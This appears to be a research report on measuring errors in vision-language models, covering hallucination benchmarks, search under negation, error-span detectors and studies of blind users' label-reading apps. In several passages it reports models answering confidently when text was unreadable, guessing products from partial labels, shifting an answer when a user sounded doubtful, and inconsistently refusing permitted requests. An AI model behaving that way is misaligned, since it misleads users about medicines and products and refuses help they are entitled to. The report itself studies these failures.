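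A developer could therefore improve CHAIR by making captions shorter. To check for this, Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, also report recall, the share of the objects present that the caption mentions. Their method cut CHAIRₛ on LLaVA-1.5 from 47.8% to 40.0%, while recall fell only from 78.9% to 77.3%, so most of the improvement does not seem to come from leaving objects out. But they tested two models from 2023, so their results are weak evidence of a current product's error rate.

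### Yes/no questions about objects

Li and colleagues proposed a simpler test called POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation). The tester asks the model questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the correct answer is "yes" for exactly half of them. For the other half, the tester picks absent objects in one of three ways: at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. The last version, called adversarial, is the hardest. For a picture of a dining table, the tester might ask about a fork that isn't there.

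The main score is F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These are the adversarial results for four models from 2023:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Share of "yes" answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MultiModal-GPT | 50.0% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
| LLaVA | 50.8% | 67.0% | 99.1% |
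| MiniGPT-4 | 66.6% | 71.4% | 66.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 74.4% | 78.5% | 69.0% |

On POPE, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to every question, which gave it 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7%. A model that was right 65% of the time on both present and absent objects would be far more useful but would have a lower F1, 65%. A reader of POPE results therefore needs the separate accuracies for present and absent objects, or at least the share of "yes" answers.

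The bias also weakens one of the arguments for POPE. Li and colleagues found that rewording the question barely changed LLaVA's F1, whereas rewording the caption instruction changed its CHAIR score a lot. But LLaVA answered "yes" almost every time, and a model that does this scores about 67% regardless of the wording. Their evidence that the answers match the captions is stronger. InstructBLIP answered "no" for 1,303 objects and mentioned none of them in its captions.

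A model with a good POPE score doesn't necessarily answer other questions well. On images from a general question-answering benchmark, MiniGPT-4 beat LLaVA on POPE (72.5% against 66.6%), but LLaVA did better on the benchmark's own questions (50.5% against 38.7%).

For newer models, mistakes in the COCO labels have become a serious problem. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the images and found that the ranking of models changed noticeably. *SpecLook* (2026) presents a method for choosing where in an image a model should look. Of the answers its system gave after a single view, 234 were wrong according to the original labels. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right, 41 were removed as ambiguous and 56 were still wrong. The questions answered after a single view were probably the easier ones, where label errors make up more of the apparent mistakes. Even so, small differences between high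 POPE scores mean very little.

### Recall@k and median rank

For image search, recall@*k* is usually the share of queries for which the correct image appears among the first *k* results. Median rank is the middle value of the correct image's position across all queries. Suppose the correct image comes 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 8th and 400th in five searches. Recall@1 is 20%, recall@5 is 60%, recall@10 is 80% and the median rank is 3. None of these figures would change if the image ranked 400th fell to 40,000th. They describe the typical search and can hide a group of queries that fail completely.

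Results also depend on the size of the collection. If an image ranks fifth among 5,000, four images rank above it. In a shop's collection of a million similar pictures, about 800 would. A high recall@5 on a small benchmark therefore doesn't show how well the shop's search will perform.

Most benchmarks label only one image as correct for each query, although others may fit just as well. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) shows searches in which the top results satisfy the query but count as failures because the labelled image ranks lower. Recall@*k* also leaves out queries with no correct image, so it can't measure how often a shop shows green jumpers to someone who wants a green raincoat it doesn't stock.

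### Searches that exclude something

A search for "a street without cars" often returns streets full of cars. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) added statements such as "there is no dog" to COCO search queries and found that recall@5 fell by 7 to 8 points for three versions of CLIP. A model that ignores the word "no" can still do well on this test, because few pictures in an ordinary collection contain both the wanted and the unwanted object. When the team added pairs of synthetic pictures that differed in a single object, recall@5 fell by 23.0 points for one model and by 18.0 for another that its developers had trained on negation.

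The problem was clearer in multiple-choice questions. CLIP picked the correct description out of four 82% of the time when that description stated what was in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was absent, far below the 25% expected by chance. The models often chose a sentence that said an object was absent when it was in the picture, apparently because the object's name matched the picture. Larger versions of CLIP did no better. The accuracy of two medical models fell by 15.8 and 33.2 points when questions about chest X-rays included negation.

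Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Know-Thy-Not*, offer an explanation. In their simplified model, the similarity between an image and a query is a sum over concepts. Each concept contributes α × β, where α is how strongly the image shows it and β is how strongly the query's embedding points towards it. α is zero for an absent object and positive for a present one. For two pictures of a street that differ only in whether there are cars,

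$$s(\text{without cars})-s(\text{with cars})=-\alpha_{\text{cars}}\times\beta_{\text{cars}}$$

The empty street ranks higher only if β is negative. But the training pictures that match "a street without cars" contain no cars, so α is zero for them, and changing β doesn't affect how well they match the query. Training therefore doesn't push β below zero. At best, β becomes zero and both streets get the same score.

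This proof covers only the part of training that pulls matching pairs together. Training also pushes mismatched pairs apart, which could in principle produce a negative β, although Kim and colleagues argue that in practice it doesn't. To test this, they built COCO-Confusion, in which every collection includes pictures with the unwanted object. They scored searches by mean average precision, which is higher when correct images rank above incorrect ones and reaches 100 for a perfect ranking. CLIP scored 63.2, and two versions retrained on negated captions scored 68.8 and 72.9. SigLIP 2 still filled its top five results with pictures of traffic lights when the query asked for a car and no traffic light.

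The same paper proposes a fix that raised CLIP's score to 82.8 without retraining. It identifies the unwanted object in the query, estimates from the image's embedding whether that object is present, and if so subtracts a penalty from the image's match score. A VLM could also check the results, but *NegVQA* (2025) found that 20 VLMs also did poorly on negated questions. For a query that excludes cars, it would be safer to ask the VLM whether each image contains cars and have ordinary software reject those that do.

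### Marking the exact words that are wrong

Rating a whole 200-word caption as right or wrong is too coarse when only one detail is false, and a person correcting it needs to know where the error is. Three benchmarks from 2026 test whether automatic detectors can identify which words are wrong.

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which twenty-seven teams built detectors that mark the false parts of a response and sort them into inventions, wrong descriptions, misread text, miscounts and other errors. The data came from *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, for which Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected 18,400 responses from five open VLMs, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, and 1,600 in which people had made deliberate mistakes. *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses long captions of posters,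 film stills, charts, screenshots and nature photographs. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses short answers, averaging about ten words.

| | SHROOM-Visions | DetailVerifyBench | HalluWord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test data | 4,800 responses in Chinese, English, French and Italian | 1,000 captions by Gemini-3-Pro, over 200 words on average | 9,000 answers by six small VLMs |
| Who marked the errors | Three people per response | Professional annotators | GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5, with people reviewing disagreements |
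| Best score | 0.51 (overlap) | 0.13 (F1) | 0.71 (F1) |
| Best detector | Fine-tuned VLMs and combinations of models | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | GPT-6.1-sol |

Overlap is the number of characters that both the detector and the annotators marked, divided by the number that either marked. If the annotators mark 10 characters and the detector marks 15, including 8 of those 10, the overlap is 8/17, or 0.47. The best systems in the competition averaged only slightly more than this. A detector also gets a perfect score for leaving an error-free response unmarked, so part of the score doesn't measure how well it locates errors. The ranking was also unstable. When Vázquez and colleagues resampled the test data, the leading English system could plausibly have placed anywhere from first to tenth.

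Results on DetailVerifyBench are much worse. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B found 16% of the wrong tokens, and 85% of the tokens it marked as wrong were correct. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.12, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored 0.07. Errors were common, as annotators had corrected 90% of the poster captions and 26% of the nature captions. Misread text was among the easiest errors to locate, and wrong positions were among the hardest.

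Wang and colleagues also planted errors in the corrected captions, and these were far easier to detect than the real errors. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.66 on them, even though the team had removed any error that GPT-5.2 could spot without seeing the picture. A company that tests its error detector only on planted errors will badly overestimate how well it works. The detectors ranked in nearly the same order on planted errors as on real ones (a correlation of 0.86), so planted errors are still useful for choosing between detectors.

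On HalluWord, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.71 on five of the six VLMs, compared with 0.70 for Shi and colleagues' own trained detector, OmniDetect, and 0.69 for Gemini-3.8-Flash. On the sixth VLM, which OmniDetect had not seen in training, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.66, OmniDetect 0.65 and Gemini-3.8-Flash 0.64. The detectors did best on counting and reading text, and OmniDetect did worst on size and shape.

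The jump from 0.13 to 0.71 doesn't show that detectors improved fivefold during 2026, because HalluWord's answers are about a twentieth as long and come from small models whose mistakes may be more obvious. GPT-6.1-sol also helped produce the labels, with access to the reference answers. The two labelling models agreed exactly on 83% of responses, and their shared labels became the standard without a person checking each one. Any mistake GPT-6.1-sol makes both as labeller and as detector would count in its favour. A fairer comparison would run the newer models on Gemini-3-Pro's long captions.

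### Using one model to grade another

These results support using a model for a first check of short answers and for comparing systems, but not for certifying that a long caption is correct. Models didn't seem to be especially bad at grading their own output. Gemini-3-Pro scored 0.10 on its own captions, better than most of the other models, but every score was so low that this is weak evidence.

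A model judge can still help to estimate an error rate if people check some of its decisions. Suppose the judge flags a share *q* of all captions. People review a random sample and find that it flags a share *s* of the captions with errors and a share *f* of those without. The true error rate is then

$$e=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

If the judge flags 12% of captions, catches 70% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones, the error rate is (0.12 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or about 11%. If it catches only half of the bad ones, with the other figures unchanged, the error rate is about 16%.

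The human check has to be repeated for each new captioning model. GPT-6.1-sol's F1 in HalluWord was 0.79 on answers from LLaVA-1.5 and 0.63 on answers from GLM-4.6V-Flash, a newer model. The drop is partly because wrong words are rarer in GLM-4.6V-Flash's answers, which tends to lower F1. But if the newer model's mistakes are also subtler, a developer who keeps using the old values of *s* and *f* will overestimate its accuracy.

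### Choosing a measure for each use

No standard measure fits all five uses from the cost analysis, and for some of them people have to do the marking.

| Use | Main measure | What to report with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading labels and letters | Share of items with every critical detail right, such as name, strength, amount, timing and date | Which details fail most often |
| Alt text on web pages | Share of descriptions with a false statement, marked by people on a sample | Share that leave out the point of the image |
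| Drafting medical image reports | Clinically significant errors per report, marked by radiologists | Omissions, counted separately |
| Product search | Recall@10 on the shop's own catalogue | Share of results that contain something the shopper excluded, and results for items not in stock |
| Checking news photographs | Recall@10 for finding the original from cropped or edited copies | Share of wrong places, dates and photographers in the answers |

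CIDEr and CLIPScore don't appear in the table because neither gives an error rate. People can still use CLIPScore to sort a large archive and review the worst-matching descriptions first. CHAIR and POPE are useful for checking whether a new version of a model invents more everyday objects than the old one.

A test of label reading should count an answer as correct only if every detail is right. If a model reads each of five details correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right on about 90% of labels. The tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers, since a refusal may prompt the user to take another photograph. The test photographs should come from the people who will use the app, because a model that reads a flat, well-lit label may fail on one that curves around a bottle in someone's hand.

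## Testing on the photographs and questions that users bring

Benchmarks such as COCO consist mostly of clear, well-framed photographs. People who can't see the screen often take pictures that are blurred, tilted or cut off part of the label, and they ask about details that a benchmark may not cover, such as a cooking time. A good benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model will work well for them.

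VizWiz is a large public collection of such pictures. It began as an app that let blind people send a photograph and a question to sighted helpers. Researchers later turned the photographs into test sets.

### The same models on clear and flawed photographs

*It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang et al., 2025) began with a March 2025 survey of 86 blind and low-vision people in the US about how they used AI to identify household products. About two-thirds would mostly or always rely on AI alone to read a food label, and 45% would do so for a medicine label. Of those who answered the question, 67% called taking a good photograph the hardest part. The most common error was a caption that was accurate but left out something critical, such as what kind of beans were in the can.

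The team used these answers to decide that a correct caption had to name the product, the brand and the variety. For a can of Great Value light red kidney beans, "a can of beans" counted as wrong. They selected 1,859 VizWiz photographs that each showed a single product, had four VLMs caption every one, and marked all 7,436 captions by hand without knowing which model had written them.

| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
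| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 729 | 98.4% | 95.9% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| One quality problem | 460 | 83.0% | 78.5% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| Several problems | 670 | 69.3% | 66.4% | 35.7% | 27.9% |
| All flawed photographs | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 44.1% | 36.4% |

GPT-4.1, the best model, made an error on about one in 60 clear photographs and one in four flawed ones. Comparing models on clear photographs was also misleading. Molmo did slightly better than Llama on clear photographs but clearly worse on flawed ones. Molmo trailed GPT-4.1 by 11 points on clear photographs and by 41 points on photographs with several problems.

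Blur lowered accuracy the most. GPT-4.1 identified 89% of products when the only problem was rotation, 84% when it was framing and 78% when it was blur. With both blur and rotation, it identified 57%. Garg and colleagues also estimate that blur cuts the odds of a correct caption (the ratio of right to wrong captions) by 88%. The fall in accuracy is smaller. In their statistical model, GPT-4.1 drops from 97% accuracy (about 37 right captions for each wrong one) to 82% (between four and five).

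When part of a label was missing, the models often guessed the rest. One photograph showed a 12-pack of Sprite Zero with the word "Sprite" out of frame. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three called it Pepsi. Gemini described a blurred can of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup. Tiny changes in framing could also matter. Models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, when half of the "M" was out of frame, but succeeded with a second photograph that included the whole letter, although it was still blurred and sideways.

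GPT-4.1 identified 98.5% of products with curved labels when the photographs were clear, so the curve mattered less than one might expect. But a model can recognise a brand without reading every word, and survey respondents complained that their tools wouldn't read all the instructions on an eye-drop bottle.

### What the selection of photographs leaves out

The 75% figure is probably too high for everyday use. A photograph entered the test only if at least three of five crowd workers could describe it. The researchers then dropped every product they could not confidently identify, which helped to shrink the flawed set from 1,696 photographs to 1,130. These exclusions make sense for testing whether a model misses things that people can see. But users also take photographs that nobody can make out, and the test can't show whether a model responds to those by asking for another picture, as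 a good app should.

It also doesn't cover expiry dates or ingredient lists, which the researchers could not mark reliably. Medicine packages may be harder to read than groceries. Garg and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photographs of medicine packages were legible.

However, at least four of five crowd workers had to agree that a photograph had a quality problem, so the flawed set contains few mildly blurred pictures, which would probably have been easier.

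The accuracy that users get depends on *p*, the share of their photographs that are flawed. With GPT-4.1's results,

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p)\times 98.4\% + p\times 74.9\%$$

This gives 91% if 30% of the photographs are flawed, and 80% if 80% of them are flawed. The researchers' selection rules determined the proportion of flawed photographs in the test set, so a developer has to measure *p* in the photographs that the app's own users take.

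### Good descriptions, worse answers

People ask about more than products. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 blind and low-vision people used VisionPal, an app built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for two weeks between October and December 2024. The app described each photograph in one sentence, and the user could then ask questions about it. The participants made 551 diary entries.

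About 92% of the descriptions contained no false statements. The researchers scored each description 3 if it had no false statements, 2 if it had one and 1 if it was worse, and the average was 2.9.

Participants asked 626 follow-up questions, and the researchers judged that 549 of them could be answered from the photograph. The results for these were much worse, especially for questions about text or graphics.

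| Response | All answerable questions (549) | Questions about text or graphics (156) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, or incomplete but with nothing false | 346 (63.0%) | 64 (41.0%) |
| At least partly false | 122 (22.2%) | 54 (34.6%) |
| Declined to answer | 59 (10.8%) | 28 (17.9%) |
| Ignored the question or failed technically | 22 (4.0%) | 10 (6.4%) |

These percentages include questions that got no answer. Of the 468 answers that users received, 26% contained something false, and for text and graphics, 46% did. Many of the errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

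Leaving out the 77 unanswerable questions makes the app look better or worse depending on how it handled them. It gave false answers to 32% of all the questions if it invented an answer to every unanswerable one, and to 19% if it declined them all. The true figure is probably closer to 32%, because Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues observed that the model still gave confident answers when text was unreadable. In *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Hildebrandt (2026) reported this April that systems in newer research also often answered without any sign of uncertainty when the evidence was weak.

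The refusals were mostly about privacy. VisionPal transcribed a letter about one participant's salary in full but refused to read another participant's mail. A test that treats every refusal as sensible caution would overrate the app.

Participants rated their trust in VisionPal's information at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and their satisfaction at 4.13. *Understanding Use Cases for AI-Powered Visual Interpretation Services* (Gonzalez, Collins and Azenkot, 2024) reports an earlier diary study by some of the same researchers, in which 16 people used an app with an older Microsoft captioning model. Trust averaged 2.43 out of 4 in that study, compared with 3.07 for VisionPal when converted to the same scale. The average accuracy score for descriptions was 1.96 out of 3.

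VisionPal's descriptions were surely better, but the two accuracy scores don't measure quite the same thing. In the earlier study, a description got 3 points if it matched how a person would describe the scene. In the later one, it only had to avoid false statements, which is easier in a single sentence. The trust ratings are also hard to interpret, because participants gave one rating for the whole entry. An accurate description of a medicine bottle could easily have raised their trust in the wrong dose that followed.

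### Why answers fail more often than descriptions

When a model describes a photograph, it can omit whatever it can't make out, and the description won't be marked wrong. If the user then asks for a specific detail, such as the dose of a medicine, the model has to give it or decline. Users also tend to ask about whatever the description omitted, which is often small print. VisionPal correctly answered 77% of questions about visual features such as colour and 58% of questions that asked it to identify something. It did worse on questions about text than on either of these.

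Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues also suspect that training discourages models from admitting uncertainty. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer a helpful-sounding answer to "I am unsure". This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

The paper also cites research in which models became less reliable as conversations grew longer. Conversation length can't explain much here, because the average VisionPal conversation contained only 1.7 questions. A developer could test its effect by asking for the dose in the first request. If the model gets the dose wrong just as often, the cause is the small print rather than the length of the conversation.

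### When users decide what counts as success

In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied Be My AI, a commercial app that describes photographs and answers questions about them. Eleven blind people used it in a laboratory at the University of Maryland and then for ten days in their daily lives, producing 418 interactions.

Most of the diary interactions included a follow-up of up to 60 words from the user, and participants called 83% of these successful. VisionPal answered only 57% of answerable questions fully correctly. The gap doesn't establish a difference in quality, because the apps, participants and judges all differed. In the Maryland study, the users judged success without being able to see the picture. One participant realised that a bag of salad couldn't have expired in February 2024, but a few others accepted false readings of microwave panels and washing-machine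 knobs, which they may have counted as successes.

Correct answers can also take too long to reach. In the diaries, the median interaction had 10 words from the user and 160 from the app. Be My AI describes the whole photograph before it accepts a question, and six of the 11 participants found this a serious limitation. One was looking for her keys in an unfamiliar room and had to listen to "a bunch of information that I did not want." In October, *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) covered a University of Maryland study of Be My AI, apparently this one, and presented the long answers as the main finding. A test could measure this problem by counting the words a user hears before reaching the information they need.

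The questions had changed as well. In VizWiz, 44% of questions asked what something was. In the Be My AI diaries, only 9% of interactions included such a question, probably because the first description had already named the object. Users far more often asked for further description (40%) or particular text (20%). In another 10% of interactions, they asked where something was or which way it faced, although the app's terms warn against using it as a mobility aid. If a 2026 app is tested on VizWiz's original questions, nearly half the test will therefore cover something users now seldom need to ask.

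Tests on single photographs also leave out users' ability to send more. When the needed information was absent or unreadable, Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that sending more photographs solved the problem in 66% of cases. An app that asks for a better photograph and explains how to take it may help more than a slightly more accurate model. In Garg and colleagues' survey, 47 people commented on Be My AI's feedback about photographs. Of these, 26 had found it useful and 21 had mixed or negative views, often because it reported a bad photograph without explaining how to fix it.

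### Live video

Live video should remove some of these problems, since the user can move the camera while talking. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT's Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT handled simple questions about still scenes well but failed when blind and visually impaired participants wanted guidance through changing ones. It did not keep track of routes they had already taken. When asked about a jar of oregano, it still guessed, giving typical ingredients instead of reading the label.

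Live assistants also wait for a question, but a person who is walking needs to hear about obstacles without asking. Participants valued ChatGPT as an addition to their existing navigation skills, not a replacement.

A test on still frames from a video would miss most of this. The tester needs to record when each answer arrives and whether it is still true by then. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, an answer that comes three seconds late describes a scene about four metres back. The tester should also count the things the assistant failed to mention. To test the assistant's memory, the user could walk past a door, turn a corner and ask the way back to it.

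### Differences between people and places

An average can hide poor performance for a group of people. In the Maryland study, the short conversations that ended in failure came from only five of the 11 participants. VisionPal repeatedly refused to tell one participant about gender or eye colour, while two others got descriptions of their own appearance without trouble. Both studies had too few participants to show whether such differences are related to gender, skin tone or any other group characteristic.

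Country and language are likely sources of error. Most of the products in Garg and colleagues' photographs are American, and the researchers expect that models have seen far fewer pictures of products from countries where English isn't the main language, though they didn't test this. All but two of VisionPal's users lived in the US. Even the 98% for clear photographs may not hold for a developer in Poland or Kenya.

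A tester can compare languages by keeping the photographs the same and having native speakers translate the questions. Countries are harder to compare because the products, phones and lighting may all differ. It is worth reporting both the overall difference between countries, which is what users experience, and the difference when the photographs are of similar quality, which helps show whether the model recognizes local products.

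When captions mention gender, the people in the photographs should state their own gender, because annotators who guess from appearance may make the same mistakes as the captions. People can also choose their own skin tone from a printed scale, since lighting changes how it looks in a picture. In image search, a query such as "nurse" has no single correct result, so the tester can compare the share of men among the top results with their share among all the pictures of nurses in the collection.

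These comparisons need more data than most people expect. For two groups with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of tasks needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If a model is right 90% of the time for one group and 85% for another, a test needs about 680 tasks per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A test with 50 photographs per group would usually miss the difference, and its developer might wrongly report that there was none.

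### A sampling plan

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, so the percentages above aren't a reliable guide to an app that runs on a 2026 model. A developer can still use the same methods to test the app's current model.

A reasonable test of an app that reads labels and answers questions about photographs would collect 2,000 tasks from 200 people, ten from each. Each task would include every photograph the person took, every question they asked and the last answer they got, so that the app gets credit for asking for a better picture. The 200 should include beginners, whom the VisionPal study lacked, and people with different phones and degrees of sight. Collection should span several seasons, since VisionPal participants kept their diaries during a holiday period, when some were travelling.

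Recruiting many people matters more than collecting many tasks from each. Someone with shaky hands will take one blurred photograph after another, so their tenth task adds less information than a stranger's first. The usual correction is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of tasks per person and ρ is how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more than anyone else's) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.1, the 2,000 tasks are worth about 1,050 independent ones. With 20 people contributing 100 tasks each, they would be worth only about 180.

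The tester should choose tasks at random from those participants actually did, and keep the unreadable photographs, because people will otherwise send in their best pictures. The tester should also take care over consent, since 16.5% of the VisionPal entries contained sensitive material such as medical or financial details. Participants should be able to withdraw any item, but the tester should record what kind of task each withdrawn item involved, to show whether the test has too few of some kinds, such as reading bank letters.

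Wherever possible, testers should take the correct answer from the object itself, for example by having a sighted helper copy the text from the packet when the participant takes the photograph. Testers then never have to drop a product because the photograph is too poor to identify it, and they can tell whether the model read the label, guessed it or should have declined to answer.

Dangerous tasks are rare, so the test should include more of them than a purely random sample would. The overall error rate then has to weight each type of task by its share of real use, *W*:

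$$e = \sum_h W_h\, e_h$$

Here is an example with invented shares and error rates. The first three rows include only tasks that the photographs make answerable.

| Type of task | Share of real use | Tasks in the test | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicines and allergens | 5% | 600 | 8% |
| Other text | 25% | 500 | 15% |
| Objects, colours and scenes | 60% | 500 | 5% |
| Questions the photographs can't answer | 10% | 400 | 30% |

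The weighted error rate is 10.2%, plus or minus about two percentage points if ρ is 0.1. Dividing the total number of wrong answers by 2,000 would give 13.4%. The shares can come from a random sample of the app's logs, sorted by hand, if users have agreed to that.

The medicine row has 600 tasks so that, if the model makes no mistakes, the tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 0.5%, the limit in the earlier example of an app that also checks the barcode. This assumes the mistakes are independent. If they cluster in a few people's photographs, the tester needs photographs from more people.

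A shop can apply the same plan to its search logs. It should sample searches at random, because the most popular ones are probably the easiest, and include searches that led to no clicks. A test on news photographs should include the cropped screenshots that readers upload as well as the originals.

The test has to be repeated whenever the model changes, and a provider may change a model without renaming it. Garg and colleagues could specify a dated version of GPT-4.1, but Google offered no such version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers also used settings that allow a model to give the same photograph different captions, so a tester who uses such settings should run each task several times. Half of the tasks can stay the same between rounds to show whether the model has improved. The other half should be new each time, because users change their questions as they learn what the app can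 do.

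## Helping users notice errors, and deciding when the system should not answer

A wrong answer about a label does less harm if the user notices it, and none if the system declines to give it. In the cost formula, noticing errors lowers *u*, the share of wrong outputs that people act on. Declining to answer lowers *e*, the share of outputs that are wrong, but every refusal leaves the user without an answer.

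### How people check a description without seeing the picture

*Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 26 blind people about how they check the output of apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar interviews with six blind or low-vision people. Most of the examples in this table come from these interviews.

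| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Touch and sound | The wrong object, as when an app suggested that a pack of corn on the cob was an ice pop | Anything printed, such as the strength of tablets in identical bottles |
| Prior knowledge | Nonsense ("dot corn" for "dot com") and contradictions (drinks that the user's regular bar doesn't sell) | Plausible errors, such as reading 10/01 as October 1 when it meant January 10 |
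| Another photograph | Errors caused by blur, glare or bad framing | Errors that the model also makes on good photographs |
| A second app | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models make |
| A barcode | The wrong product | Expiry dates, a doctor's instructions, and products missing from the database |
| A sighted person | Most visible errors, including omissions | The helper's own misreadings |

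Checking a description against what they already know takes users no extra time, but they often lack that knowledge when they most need it. Someone who already knows what a letter says has little reason to photograph it. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 BLV people, one of whom caught a wrong measurement only because they knew the subject. Prior knowledge can also make users doubt a correct description. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study doubted that there was a vending machine in a school staff room because they had never come across one there. A coworker later confirmed it.

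Other checks take more effort. One participant in Sakib and colleagues' study photographs an object three or four times from different angles and believes the answer if it stays the same. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues found that conversations with Be My AI lasted up to 21 turns, partly because people needed several attempts to take a usable photograph.

Some users question the app instead. One asked whether a shirt was really red, and the app changed its answer to maroon. The user had no way to tell whether the second answer was better or the model had changed it only because the user sounded doubtful.

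Apart from asking a sighted person, these checks mostly test what is in the description, so they rarely reveal what it left out, such as a warning on a medicine box. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), ten blind or low-vision people made clay copies of 3D models from spoken descriptions. The descriptions gave them a general impression of each model but not enough detail to specify changes, because the changes depended on features they didn't know to ask about.

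These checks also work only if the user hears the answer before the system acts on it. An AI agent could misread a form and then submit it, so Sakib and colleagues recommend that agents ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

Few studies have measured how many errors people catch. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) describes a study in which 12 BLV people tried to spot errors in their own homes. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) reports that, in earlier research, BLV people identified only about half of object recognition errors. That would put *u* at about 50%, the figure assumed for medicine labels in the earlier cost example. People who aren't looking for errors would probably catch fewer.

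### Why people trust wrong answers

Sakib and colleagues found that users often blamed themselves when an app failed. One user said, "It's garbage in, garbage out," and listed bad lighting and holding the camera too close or too far away as causes. These users are partly right, since the models Garg and colleagues tested made far more errors on flawed photos. But an app still makes a mistake if it names the wrong product when it could have asked for a better photo.

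Users who blame their own photograph for an error are also unlikely to report the app, which hides the error from the developer. Six interviews can't show how common self-blame is. A developer could find out by asking users, after a known error, what they think went wrong.

BLV users are generally cautious about these tools. Before Chen and colleagues' study began, its 15 participants rated the reliability of AI descriptions at 4.56 out of 7. One participant in Sakib and colleagues' study double-checks medicine but doesn't mind whether a can is Coke or Pepsi. Dey and colleagues' participants preferred help from a person for medical, financial and navigation tasks. Taking extra care with important tasks works only if users know in advance which answers matter. For example, a letter that seems to be advertising may contain a payment deadline.

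Chen and colleagues cite research in which blind and low-vision users found fluent but incorrect answers from vision-language models more plausible than sighted evaluators did.

### Showing users several descriptions of one picture

Chen and colleagues tested whether people notice more errors when they can compare descriptions. Nine of their 15 participants were totally blind and six had some light perception. All 15 regularly used screen readers and had used VLMs for image descriptions.

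The researchers chose nine difficult pictures, six from VizWiz and three from Reddit. Three involved tasks the models were known to do poorly, such as reading maps and graphs. Another three had poor image quality, and the last three came with questions that were a matter of opinion, such as whether a room's decor worked. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each described every picture three times, giving nine descriptions per picture.

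Participants got a single description each for three pictures, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and a merged version for the remaining three. To make the merged version, Gemini 2.5 Pro combined the nine descriptions into one text that kept their differences ("red or orange") and added a summary of where the models agreed and disagreed. The researchers varied which pictures appeared in which format. Participants had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything false, speculative or subjective, and then rated how reliable the description seemed.

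| | Single description | List of nine | Merged version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False or speculative claims correctly flagged | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the merged version as with a single description. The number of false alarms also rose, but their share of the total did not. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 78% of flags were correct with a single description, 80% with the list and 88% with the merged version.

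These figures don't give *u*, because Chen and colleagues counted only the errors that people flagged, not the ones they missed. Nine descriptions also contain more claims than one, and probably more errors, so the 4.9-fold increase overstates how much better people were at spotting them.

The fall in perceived reliability was probably justified, because the pictures were chosen to be difficult. But the study included no easy pictures, so it can't show whether people would also lose trust in accurate descriptions.

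People looked for different things depending on whether they saw one description or several. With a single description, 13 of the 24 flags were about missing detail and five were about tentative wording. One participant judged a description of a graph very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be", yet it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. With several descriptions, about 95% of the flags concerned differences between them.

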